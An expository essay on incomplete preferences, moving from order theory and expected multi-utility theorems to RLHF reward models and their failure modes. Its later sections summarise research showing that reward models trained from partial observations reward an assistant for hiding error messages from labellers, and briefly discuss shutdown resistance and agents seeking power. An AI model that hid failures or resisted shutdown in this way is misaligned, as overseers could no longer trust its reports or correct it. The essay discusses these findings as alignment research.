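Orders can have the same dimension even if one ranks many more pairs than the other. The two original statements rank only 4 pairs, and two rankings represent them. Two rankings also represent the order with 20 ranked pairs, in which meeting needs takes priority over everything else. If n yes/no features are all unconditionally good, n rankings suffice, each with a different feature first. Finding the dimension of an arbitrary order is hard. Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that deciding whether three rankings are enough is NP-complete, although there is a fast test for two.

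*Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) defines dimension slightly differently, as the smallest number of real-valued utility functions needed to represent the order. The difference matters for infinite sets, since some infinite rankings can't be written as real numbers. For finitely many worlds without ties in the order, the two definitions give the same number, because if a utility function ties two worlds, we can break the tie in any way that respects the order without losing any disagreement between utility functions needed to represent it.

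The three functions together represent the speaker's 13 pairs, but each function need not match a consideration the speaker has in mind. For example, u₁ ranks 000, where nothing is well, above 011, where someone has friends and a good safety net, and hardly anyone holds that view. u₁ is in the set only because the speaker's statements don't exclude it, and other sets of three rankings represent the same 13 pairs equally well.

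### Lotteries over worlds

The set of utility functions becomes much less arbitrary if the person can also compare lotteries. A lottery p gives each world z a probability p(z), and its expected utility under u is E_p[u], the sum of p(z)u(z) over all worlds. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed which axioms make a person with complete preferences choose as if maximising the expectation of one utility function. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory for preferences that may be incomplete. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, quotes Aumann's remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

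Aumann still looked for a single function that gives the better lottery a higher number whenever the person has a preference. Such a function also ranks lotteries that the person's preferences leave unranked. One of his theorems was false as stated. In a correction, Aumann (1964) showed that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

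Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok replaced the single function with a set in 2004. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, gives their axioms for finitely many outcomes:

1. The relation ≽ between lotteries is a preorder.
2. **Independence.** For all lotteries p, q and r and every α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.
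3. **Continuity.** For all lotteries p, q, r and s, the set of α in [0, 1] for which αp + (1 − α)q ≽ αr + (1 − α)s is closed.

Independence means that adding the same chance of the same thing to both sides never changes a comparison. Continuity means that a comparison that holds for mixtures as close as we like to some proportion also holds at that proportion. The theorem is that ≽ satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a nonempty set U of utility functions such that

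p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

The set U is unique once it is enlarged by multiplying its functions by positive numbers, adding constants, and then including all mixtures and limits of the results. Leonetti writes the enlarged set as ⟨U⟩. If U and V represent the same preferences, then ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩.

The main idea of the proof is geometric. Independence implies that whether p ≽ q depends only on the direction of the difference p − q, a list of numbers that add up to zero. The favourable directions form a convex cone because mixing two favourable comparisons gives another, and continuity makes the cone closed. Every closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space here is the set of differences that do not lower expected utility under some utility function, and U is the set of those functions.

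Dubra and colleagues proved their general theorem for outcomes that form a compact metric space, and asked whether it also held for lotteries with finitely many possible results over an arbitrary set of outcomes. Leonetti shows that it holds if the set is finite or countable, but fails for every uncountable set. The theorem therefore applies to the eight worlds, since they form a finite set.

### What independence adds

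Comparisons between lotteries can imply comparisons between worlds. Suppose the speaker says that a coin toss between 100 and 110 is better than one between 011 and 101, and that a coin toss between 100 and 101 is better than one between 011 and 110. Neither statement alone implies a ranking of 100 and 011. Mixing the two better lotteries half and half gives 100 with probability ½, and 110 and 101 with probability ¼ each. Mixing the two worse lotteries in the same way gives the same chances of 110 and 101, but with 011 in place of 100. Independence lets us remove the shared chances of 110 and 101, so 100 is better than 011.

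A set of statements can also contradict itself, when some mixture of them implies that a lottery is better than itself. We can check for this by looking for a utility function that satisfies every statement. Each statement is a linear inequality with one unknown per world, so linear programming can find such a function, or show that none exists, in time polynomial in the number of worlds. The same method can decide whether the statements imply a new comparison. As with least squares, this is practical only if there are few worlds or utility has a simple form.

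If the speaker compares only worlds, independence adds no comparisons between worlds but many between lotteries. A group of worlds is closed upwards if it contains every world that dominates one of its members. For the order with 13 pairs, one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when it gives every such group at least as much probability.

The three functions in the table rank more lotteries than that. For example, a coin toss between 111 and 100 has expected utilities of 6, 6.5 and 6, while a certainty of 010 has 1, 4 and 5, so the toss is better in every column. But the speaker never ranked 100 against 010. It may be that 100 is far worse than 010 and 111 only slightly better, in which case the toss isn't worth the risk. The toss comes out ahead only because the ranks are equally spaced.

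Recording exactly what the 13 comparisons imply about lotteries takes sixteen functions. Each is 1 on some group closed upwards and 0 elsewhere. To count them, arrange the worlds in a ring:

111, 101, 001, 000, 100, 110, 010, 011, and back to 111.

The eight direct comparisons link neighbours in this ring, and going around it, four are steps up and four are steps down. The groups we need are unbroken stretches of the ring that we enter by a step up and leave by a step down, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 of them. The function for any other upward-closed group is a sum of functions from these sixteen, up to an added constant. Three functions were enough for choices between worlds, but a decision under uncertainty requires all sixteen.

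### When probabilities are unsettled too

So far, the probabilities have been known and only the values have been incomplete. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) allows both to be incomplete. It uses "horse lotteries", a term from earlier decision theory for acts that lead to different lotteries depending on an uncertain event. In its example, the prize is a gamble between $10 and $20 if the Republicans win the next election, and a different gamble if they don't. A person may be unable to compare two such acts because they are unsure how much they value the money, how likely the Republicans are to win, or both.

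Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that incomplete strict preferences correspond to a set of pairs (p, U), where p assigns a probability to each event and U is a utility function. Their axioms require strict preference to be transitive and to satisfy independence and a form of continuity. Two more axioms keep the value of a prize nearly the same whichever event occurs.

Representing preferences with a set of utility functions requires a weaker continuity axiom than the usual one. Suppose, for example, that someone has ranked three prizes but hasn't judged the distances between them. The set then contains every function that gives the best prize utility 1, the worst 0, and the middle one a value strictly between them. The usual axiom requires the middle prize to be better than some gamble between the best and the worst, if the chance of the best is small enough. But however small that chance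 is, some function in the set ranks the gamble above the middle prize. A gamble with a 1% chance of the best prize has utility 0.01, for instance, and some functions give the middle prize only 0.005. This person's preferences therefore violate the usual axiom.

The set of pairs can also have an unexpected gap. Suppose two people have different probabilities and different utilities, but agree that one prize is better than another. Seidenfeld and colleagues cite their earlier theorem that the two people's own probability and utility pairs are the only ones that respect all the strict preferences they share, which rules out every intermediate pair.

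Averaging two people's probabilities and utilities can reverse a preference they share. Suppose Anna and Ben both give the best of three prizes utility 1 and the worst utility 0. Anna gives an event probability 0.9 and the middle prize utility 0.1, while Ben gives the event probability 0.1 and the middle prize utility 0.9. A bet that pays the middle prize if the event happens, and the worst prize otherwise, is worth 0.09 to each of them, so both prefer a 10% chance of the best prize, which is worth 0.1. With the averages, the probability and the utility are both 0.5, so the bet is worth 0.25 and ranks above the 10% chance.

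The same can happen to one person who has two views about the facts and two about values. So averaging is a poor way to fill gaps when both are in doubt, even if it seems neutral.

### Trading down to a sure loss

A set of utility functions can represent a gap in preferences between two options, but someone may still have to choose between them. A natural rule permits any option that isn't worse than another available option. However, this rule permits a sequence of choices that ends in a loss.

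In the eight-world order, 101 is better than 001, and 100 is incomparable to both. Someone who has 101 may swap it for 100, and then swap 100 for 001, because neither swap gives them a world worse than the one they give up. But they end up with 001, which is worse than the 101 they started with. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, add a ten-cent payment for swapping back to the better option, so the person can repeat the cycle and pay each time.

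The stamp collector with cyclic preferences strictly preferred every trade, so her preferences led her through the whole cycle. Here the rule only permits the first two trades, and the person could have declined either. This objection is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences, because the rule fails to forbid a loss but doesn't lead to one. It is still a fair objection to a rule that is supposed to guide choices.

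The loss comes from combining swaps that are improvements under different utility functions. In the table, the swap from 101 to 100 is an improvement under u₂ and u₃, and the swap from 100 to 001 is one under u₁. No utility function makes both swaps improvements, because it would then rank 001 above 101.

One reply is to add a rule against taking any option worse than one already passed up. After giving up 101, the person may keep 100 but may not accept 001. Under this rule, they never end up with anything worse than an option they could have kept. They also always have a permissible choice. They can keep what they have unless the new offer is better, in which case they can accept it. A better offer can't be worse than something they passed up earlier, because their present option would then be worse than that too, and the rule would have forbidden choosing it.

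Bales and colleagues point to Michael Mandler's discussion of agents who take past decisions into account like this, though they leave the problem of repeated choices aside. The drawback of the reply is that what someone may choose depends on what they gave up earlier. Two people with the same preferences may both have 100 and be offered 001, but the one who gave up 101 must refuse, while the other may accept. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let the past affect a choice whose possible results are the same, but that objection doesn't seem strong enough to make anyone complete their preferences, since people often refuse an offer because they have turned down a better one. However, a system that follows the rule has to store every option it has passed up, as well as its preferences.

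### Choosing by completions

Caspar Hare's rule, which he calls prospectism, permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one coherent completion of the person's preferences. When 101, 001 and 100 are all available, the rule permits 101 and 100 but not 001, because 101 ranks above 001 in every completion.

Martin Peterson objected in 2015 that this doesn't prevent the loss when the offers come one at a time. As Kaivanto explains, the rule doesn't require a person to use the same completion twice. They may use one that ranks 100 above 101 for the first swap and one that ranks 001 above 100 for the second. If they then pay to get 101 back, they have lost money in a way they could have foreseen. Peterson concluded that a rule permitting this can't be a theory of rational choice, and suggested that the search for rules for incomplete preferences might be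 misguided.

Kaivanto's answer is to let all the completions vote. There are three strict rankings of 101, 100 and 001 that keep 101 above 001:

1. 101, 100, 001
2. 100, 101, 001
3. 101, 001, 100

World 101 comes first in two of them, so it wins and the person keeps it. If the vote produces a single ranking, nobody who follows it can go in a circle.

The result, however, depends on which other worlds are on the list. If 111, which is better than 101 and unranked with 100, replaces 001, three rankings are again possible, but 100 is now above 101 in two of them. The person hasn't changed their mind about 101 or 100, and 111 is irrelevant to the choice between them. Counting rankings has the same defect as counting copies of worlds in Armstrong's method, because the answer depends on how somebody drew up the list.

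Kaivanto also argues that the vote gives better than even odds of picking the option that will turn out to have higher utility. The argument assumes that the preference already exists but is unknown. It may suit a person who hasn't made up their mind, but it has no clear meaning for someone who believes that the options can't be ranked.

Bales and colleagues object to prospectism for a different reason. Suppose you can't rank A against B, and still can't if a dollar is added to either one. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B, and the right box also contains a dollar. In every completion, the right box has the higher expected utility, so prospectism requires you to take it. Yet you know that, however the coin landed, you would have no preference between the boxes if you could see inside them. They conclude that it is permissible to take either box.

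The verdict in favour of the right box also depends on the odds. Suppose A goes in the right box only if a die lands on six, and B goes there otherwise. The left box then has higher expected utility on some completions, even though the dollar is still on the right, so prospectism permits choosing either box.

This is a problem for both sets of utility functions and Hare's rule. By independence, a coin toss between A with a dollar and B with a dollar is better than one between A and B. So anyone who sides with Bales and colleagues has to reject independence, or deny that a choice between two boxes depends only on the chances of getting each thing. They do the latter, and think it matters which outcome of one action would occur with which outcome of the other. Sympathy for their view depends on whether one sees the boxes before or after imagining their contents, and the example doesn't seem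 to settle whether they are right.

Another approach is to use the whole set where its members agree and a separate rule where they don't. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) studies a two-stage procedure like this for social decisions. The first stage selects an option that is better under all the admissible criteria. If there is none, the second stage compares options by their least favourable evaluation. Danan proves that if individuals may have gaps in their preferences, social preferences can't be both complete and independent under a few standard conditions, so each stage satisfies one of the two requirements.

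For a single person, the fallback needs more information than the theorem of Dubra and colleagues provides. Multiplying one utility function by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it can change which function gives the least favourable evaluation. Someone would have to put the functions on a common scale before using the fallback.

### Gaps in a machine's objectives

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have utility functions in the strict sense. His case rests on theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems in which conditions that look reasonable one at a time lead to a cycle. The simplest uses four conditions, each of which supplies one step:

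1. Start with a certain population of very happy people, all equally well off. Make everyone in it happier and add many people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't make things worse.
2. Replace that mixture with an equal population of the same size, in which everyone is only slightly better off than the people who were added. If enough people were added, this is at least as good, because it removes the inequality.
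3. Make everyone in this large population slightly happier, with lives still barely worth living. This is better.
4. The original population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, so it is at least as good as this one.

The last population is better than the first, and the first is at least as good as the last. No complete ranking satisfies all four conditions, so no utility function does either. Eckersley adds that learning the function from human feedback doesn't help, because the people giving the feedback share the intuitions behind the conditions, and the output would still be a complete ranking.

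Eckersley proposes leaving some of the comparisons open. If we keep the first three steps and leave only the fourth open, transitivity still ranks the last population above the first, which settles the fourth comparison. At least two of the steps must therefore be uncertain, and he proves this for cycles of any length.

The other version of his proposal assigns a probability to each complete ranking. Each ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities must be ¼ or more. For a cycle with k steps, the bound is 1/k.

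Eckersley's solution doesn't satisfy all four conditions, because it doesn't make the comparisons that at least two of them require. A utility function could satisfy three and violate one. Which is better depends on how much worse it is to reverse a moral judgement than to withhold it. Withholding seems better if the system can refer the question to somebody, but the difference may be small if it must act immediately. Eckersley lists several things a machine could do when it can't rank its options, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random or searching for a clearly better option, and says that none of them is ideal.

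He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. This doesn't follow from having a set of utility functions. If more resources or control would help under every function in the set, the agent prefers to have them, and the gaps in its preferences don't protect others. Elliott Thornley proposes using gaps more narrowly, by training artificial agents to have no preference between running for shorter and longer times, so that they have no reason to resist being shut down.

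### Getting the set and storing it

The theorems guarantee that a suitable set of utility functions exists, but they don't provide a way to find it or write it down. People give comparisons rather than utility functions, so someone has to work out which functions are compatible with those comparisons. For the eight worlds, this meant searching for three rankings based on the 13 pairs from the conditional preference network. Writing down the network takes three filled rows, while the three functions take 24 numbers. With twenty yes/no features, each function would take more than a million numbers.

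A formula can make the set much smaller. If connection always matters more than a safety net, and needs always matter more than both, the set of all functions wN + aS + bG with w > a > b > 0 represents the order with 27 pairs. But no set of functions of this form represents the order with 13 pairs because, as with least squares, a weighted sum loses the conditions the speaker put on both statements. Any such set ranks at least 19 pairs.

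A list of functions is also awkward to update. Suppose the speaker adds that 110 is better than 011. No other new preferences follow from this, so the number of ranked pairs rises from 13 to 14. The third ranking in the list contradicts the new statement and must be deleted. But the remaining two rankings agree on 16 pairs, including 100 over 011 and 100 over 010, which the speaker has neither stated nor implied. Deleting the functions that a new statement rules out is safe only if the set contains all the compatible functions, and storing them all usually means storing the statements.

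## Reward models trained on pairwise labels

Developers of language models also start from people's comparisons, but they fit a single utility function instead of keeping every one that fits. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two outputs for the same prompt and label which is better. A neural network called the reward model learns to score outputs so that the scores predict these labels, and the developers then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the systems trained with this method or a variant of it.

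### One score for each output

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

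Least squares needed a weight for each comparison. A reward model instead uses how often each output wins, so an output that wins 73% of the time against another should score 1 higher. If all the labels for a pair agree, a larger gap between the two scores always fits the labels better, and a small penalty on large scores keeps them finite. For the eight direct comparisons in the eight-world example, the scores approach the same pattern as the least-squares function when the penalty is very small. They again depend only on how many of the three features are good.

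Labellers compare outputs or, in robotics and games, short stretches of behaviour, rather than whole worlds. In effect, a label compares two worlds that share a prompt and differ in the response. The prompt therefore acts as a condition, like a parent in a conditional preference network. If the prompt states whether needs are met, and the two outputs specify connection and the safety net, the labels can express both of the speaker's original statements.

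However, no label compares outputs across prompts, so we can add any amount to all the scores for one prompt without changing any prediction. The labels therefore don't determine the order of the worlds in the 16 mixed pairs, but the scores still put them in some order.

### What the formula assumes

Like any utility function, the score ranks or ties every pair and rules out cycles. It also determines how preference strengths combine. If A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four, the two odds of three to one multiply to nine to one, so A must beat C 90% of the time. People whose answers don't follow this rule may still have a consistent ranking, as in the least-squares examples where the margins didn't add up.

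A prediction of one half can have several causes. The labellers may find outputs A and B equally good, or be unable to rank them and pick at random. Half may strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. A three-way cycle of equally strong preferences also gives equal scores, as it does with least squares.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) traces part of the problem to data collection. Labellers generally have to choose one of two outputs and can't answer that the outputs are incomparable, so a fully rational labeller with gaps in their preferences can appear to be making mistakes.

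Accepting "no preference" as an answer doesn't solve this. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) records this answer as half a vote for each option, which is right for a tie but not for a gap. In the speaker's original ranking, 110 is better than 100, and 101 is unranked with both. Suppose a labeller compares each pair equally often, always picks 110 over 100, and answers "no preference" for the other two pairs. The best-fitting reward model scores 101 halfway between the other two worlds. It predicts that the labeller would choose 110 over 101 68% of the time, and 101 over 100 just as often.

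Deleting the "no preference" answers gives the same order. With no labels about 101, the penalty sets its score to zero, which is again halfway between the other two. Recording the gap would require a separate "I can't rank these" answer and a second reward model output to predict it.

### Contexts that nobody recorded

Labellers often disagree because of information that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who they are, what day it is or which instructions they followed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context and proves that if labellers compare all pairs of outputs equally often, the fitted scores rank the outputs by Borda count, which here is the average share of comparisons that an output wins.

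We can see why from the conditions for the best fit. Let p(A, B) be the share of labels that prefer A to B. Without a penalty, setting the derivative with respect to r(A) to zero gives

Σ 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))) = Σ p(A, B),

where both sums run over all the other outputs B. The model's predicted wins for A must equal its actual wins. If we add one half to each side for a comparison of A with itself, the left side becomes the same function of the score for every output. This function rises with the score, so an output with more wins must have a higher score. The penalty adds another term that rises with the score, which doesn't change the argument.

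Suppose people rank three outputs A > B > C in 60% of contexts and B > C > A in the other 40%.

| Output | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although A beats B 60% of the time. A comes first if we drop C, or if we keep C but nobody compares it with B. In the second case, the fit gives B and C equal scores, even though B is better than C in every context.

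A beats each of the others head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select such an option. The review also cites Dai and Fleisig's point that the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as the labels come in. This makes the dependence on C more worrying, because the list of outputs is whatever the developers happened to sample.

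Siththaranjan and colleagues add that labellers may have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the 60% who favour A could claim that C is better than B. The averages would then be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win.

With the context recorded, only the preference for B over C holds in both cases. A set of two utility functions, one for each context, would represent that preference and leave A unranked against B and C.

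Someone who has to choose one output for all contexts might prefer the one with the highest average value, but the labels don't determine which output that is. Suppose B is always worth 1 and C is always worth 0. If A is worth 10 in the first context and −1 in the second, its average is 5.6, the highest of the three. If A is worth 2 and −10 instead, its average is −2.8, the lowest, but the labels are the same. In the first case, the majority prefers the output with the higher average in every pair, yet the fitted reward model still ranks B first.

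Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from such labels. They also show that the usual fit does recover it under some conditions, roughly when the hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to each output's value.

Their example of a harmful case is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. The information slightly inconveniences the majority and is very valuable to the rest, but each label counts equally, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

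### Finding out that a context is missing

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their ideas on a public Anthropic data set in which labellers had judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on all the labels together gets no information about which standard applied. The researchers then used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers, to check how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one.

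They also tried models that give each output a distribution of scores instead of a single number. A cautious user can judge an output by a score near the bottom of its distribution. The table includes the version with the larger improvement, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores.

| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with labels for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
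| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ordinary use | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious use | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution alone made matters slightly worse, and the improvement came from using it cautiously. The models could also be used to detect that something was missing. The outputs explained 63% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 53% for the harmlessness labels, but only 41% for the two together.

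A distribution for each output still contains less information than a record of the contexts. These models treat the scores of two outputs as independent, so they can't represent some simple patterns of preference. Suppose half of the contexts rank four outputs A > B > C > D, and the other half rank them C > D > A > B. A is better than B in every context, so every possible score of A must be above every possible score of B. The same is true of C and D. But B sometimes beats C, so some score of B must be above some score of C. A must therefore always score higher than D, although D is better than A in half of the contexts. Two utility functions, one for each ranking, can represent this pattern.

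### What the labeller is comparing

In robotics and games, labellers usually compare short segments of behaviour. A segment is only part of a world, so interpreting a label also requires an assumption about the rest of that world. The standard approach applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the sum of the rewards within each segment, so it does not account for whether the segment leaves the agent in a good or bad position.

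Knox and colleagues propose that labels track regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment is

V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that an ideal agent would collect from that point on. Suppose each step costs 1 until the agent reaches its goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a sum of −2. The first segment has no regret. The second has a regret of 4, for the two wasted steps and the two needed to undo them. Most people would prefer the first.

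In another of the paper's examples, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the other shows a car narrowly avoiding a crash but scraping the wall. The first segment has the higher sum of rewards because it ends before the crash. Ranking by regret puts the second segment higher.

The choice of model also affects what can be learned from the labels. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. If labellers always prefer the higher sum of rewards, they rank the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. Labellers who compared regret would give different labels in the two cases, because they would judge the decision and not its result. When labellers compare sums, a reward model can learn the size of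 the differences between rewards only from how often they pick the lower sum.

Even with such noise, the labels don't fully determine the reward, because adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long segments has the higher sum. A reward of +1 for each step before the goal therefore fits the labels exactly as well as −1, but makes it best never to reach the goal.

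Knox and colleagues collected labels from crowd workers for a delivery game on a grid. The game gave rewards for reaching the destination and collecting coins, and penalties for rough roads and hitting a sheep. Regret predicted these labels better than summed reward, and the reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour. This supports the regret model for a game that people can master quickly. The model assumes that labellers recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely in a field they don't know well.

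Labellers may also see only part of what happened. Lang and colleagues assume that such a labeller forms beliefs about the rest and compares the average value of the possibilities. In their main example, an assistant has to install software and can hide error messages, while the labeller sees only a log. When one of the programs is missing from the log, the labeller can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation. A labeller who thinks a hidden failure is unlikely may prefer this log to one with an error message. Training then rewards the assistant for hiding failures.

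"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves a general result for cases where the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to the labels but not in fact, and the policy that is actually best scores lower on the labels. Compared with the actual best policy, the one the labels favour must make labellers overestimate its results more, sacrifice real value so that they underestimate its results less, or both. An assistant sacrifices value in this way when it fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that an installation worked.

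In Huelsman's terms, a labeller who sees two partial descriptions may know only that one outcome possibly dominates the other. The reward model cannot record this and treats the label as a preference between the complete outcomes.

Developers who knew exactly what labellers believed could correct for this. Lang and colleagues tested this correction with simulated labellers in four settings. The standard method never found the best policy, while the corrected one found it in three settings, once by what they consider luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages. The labels therefore determine only an average of the values of these two outcomes, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't separate them.

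### Reward models that allow cycles

Hidden context and partial information both affect what the scores mean. A different line of work changes the form of the model so that it can represent cycles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each output a list of numbers. In the simplest version, A has two numbers (a₁, a₂), B has (b₁, b₂), and the strength of the preference for A over B is

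s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

The probability that A wins is 1/(1 + exp(−s(A, B))). Swapping A and B reverses the sign of s, so the probabilities that A wins and that B wins sum to 1. If the second number is 1 for every output, s equals a₁ − b₁ and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The three outputs form a cycle if we draw them as arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. Then s is 0.87 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, so each output beats the next 70% of the time. Longer arrows bring this closer to 100%. With enough numbers for each output, the model can represent any set of pairwise strengths. It needs only one list of numbers per output, whereas a network that takes two outputs together as input has to process every pair separately.

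Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four small data sets of cyclic preferences, with 216 to 363 instances each. It predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got between 50% and 62.9% right. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle, so no model that gives each option a single score could have got more than 67% right.

The cycles in this test were artificial, however. The responses already had separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and the researchers changed which quality they used from one comparison to the next. For instance, A might beat B on honesty and B might beat C on helpfulness. Recording the quality used in each comparison would remove the cycle. The test therefore shows that the model can store a cycle, but not that people's overall preferences contain many.

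On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the new preference model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% when built on a small language model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% when built on a larger one. GPT-4 Turbo then compared its own answers with those of chatbots trained with the new model. After three rounds of training, these chatbots beat GPT-4 Turbo more often than chatbots trained with Bradley–Terry scores did, but their answers were also longer. After a correction for length, they won less often than the Bradley–Terry chatbots in all four comparisons.

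*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) reports that Bradley–Terry is still the usual choice, and looks for ways to represent cyclic preferences. A cycle has no best output to train towards, so Zhang and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. For a cycle of three equally strong preferences, this policy produces each output a third of the time.

Such a model allows intransitive preferences, but it still assigns a strength to every pair, so it can't distinguish a missing preference from a tie either.

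### When values don't share a scale

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that using a single number as the reward is a basic flaw because it can't represent two options as incomparable. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The two options may be good and bad in such different ways that they are incomparable.

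They suggest several representations that could record the gap, including conditional preference networks, rewards with several components, and utilities given as intervals. They accept that a replacement must be compact, and that a bare list of comparisons would give little guidance in new situations.

A chatbot has to answer every prompt, so it must choose between outputs even if nobody can rank them, but choosing an output doesn't require recording it as better. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people evaluate their options by each value, combine the evaluations where they can, and then decide using a ranking that may have gaps. A system built this way could handle a gap with one of the fallbacks that Eckersley lists, such as asking a human, and its developers could see which choices involved gaps.

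The usual training procedure maximises the score r minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original language model. At the optimum, this multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). In the earlier example, the labeller expressed no preference between 110 and 101, but the fitted reward model scored 110 about 0.76 higher. With β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds in favour of 110 by about 1,900, making it nearly certain to be chosen over 101.

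The reply is stronger for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people are often willing to trade off their values within a particular context, and that a single reward may then be adequate. They are concerned about systems that work across many contexts. If such a system had a separate reward function for each context and maximised the total, it would also be comparing contexts with each other, so it would have a reason to steer users towards requests that are easier to satisfy.

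Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the system rank two courses of events only if the same contexts occur in both at the same times. The labels have a similar limit, since they compare only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons between prompts come from adding up the scores. Leaving out those comparisons would avoid the incentive to change the context, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build this into large systems.

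For general assistants, they would replace preferences as the target with norms for the assistant's role, which the people affected would have to agree on. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) shares their doubts about preference data, since choices can't reveal a preference that doesn't exist. But it objects that norms can be incommensurable too. For example, an assistant that should be both honest and kind may have to choose between two answers that neither its users nor its norms can rank.
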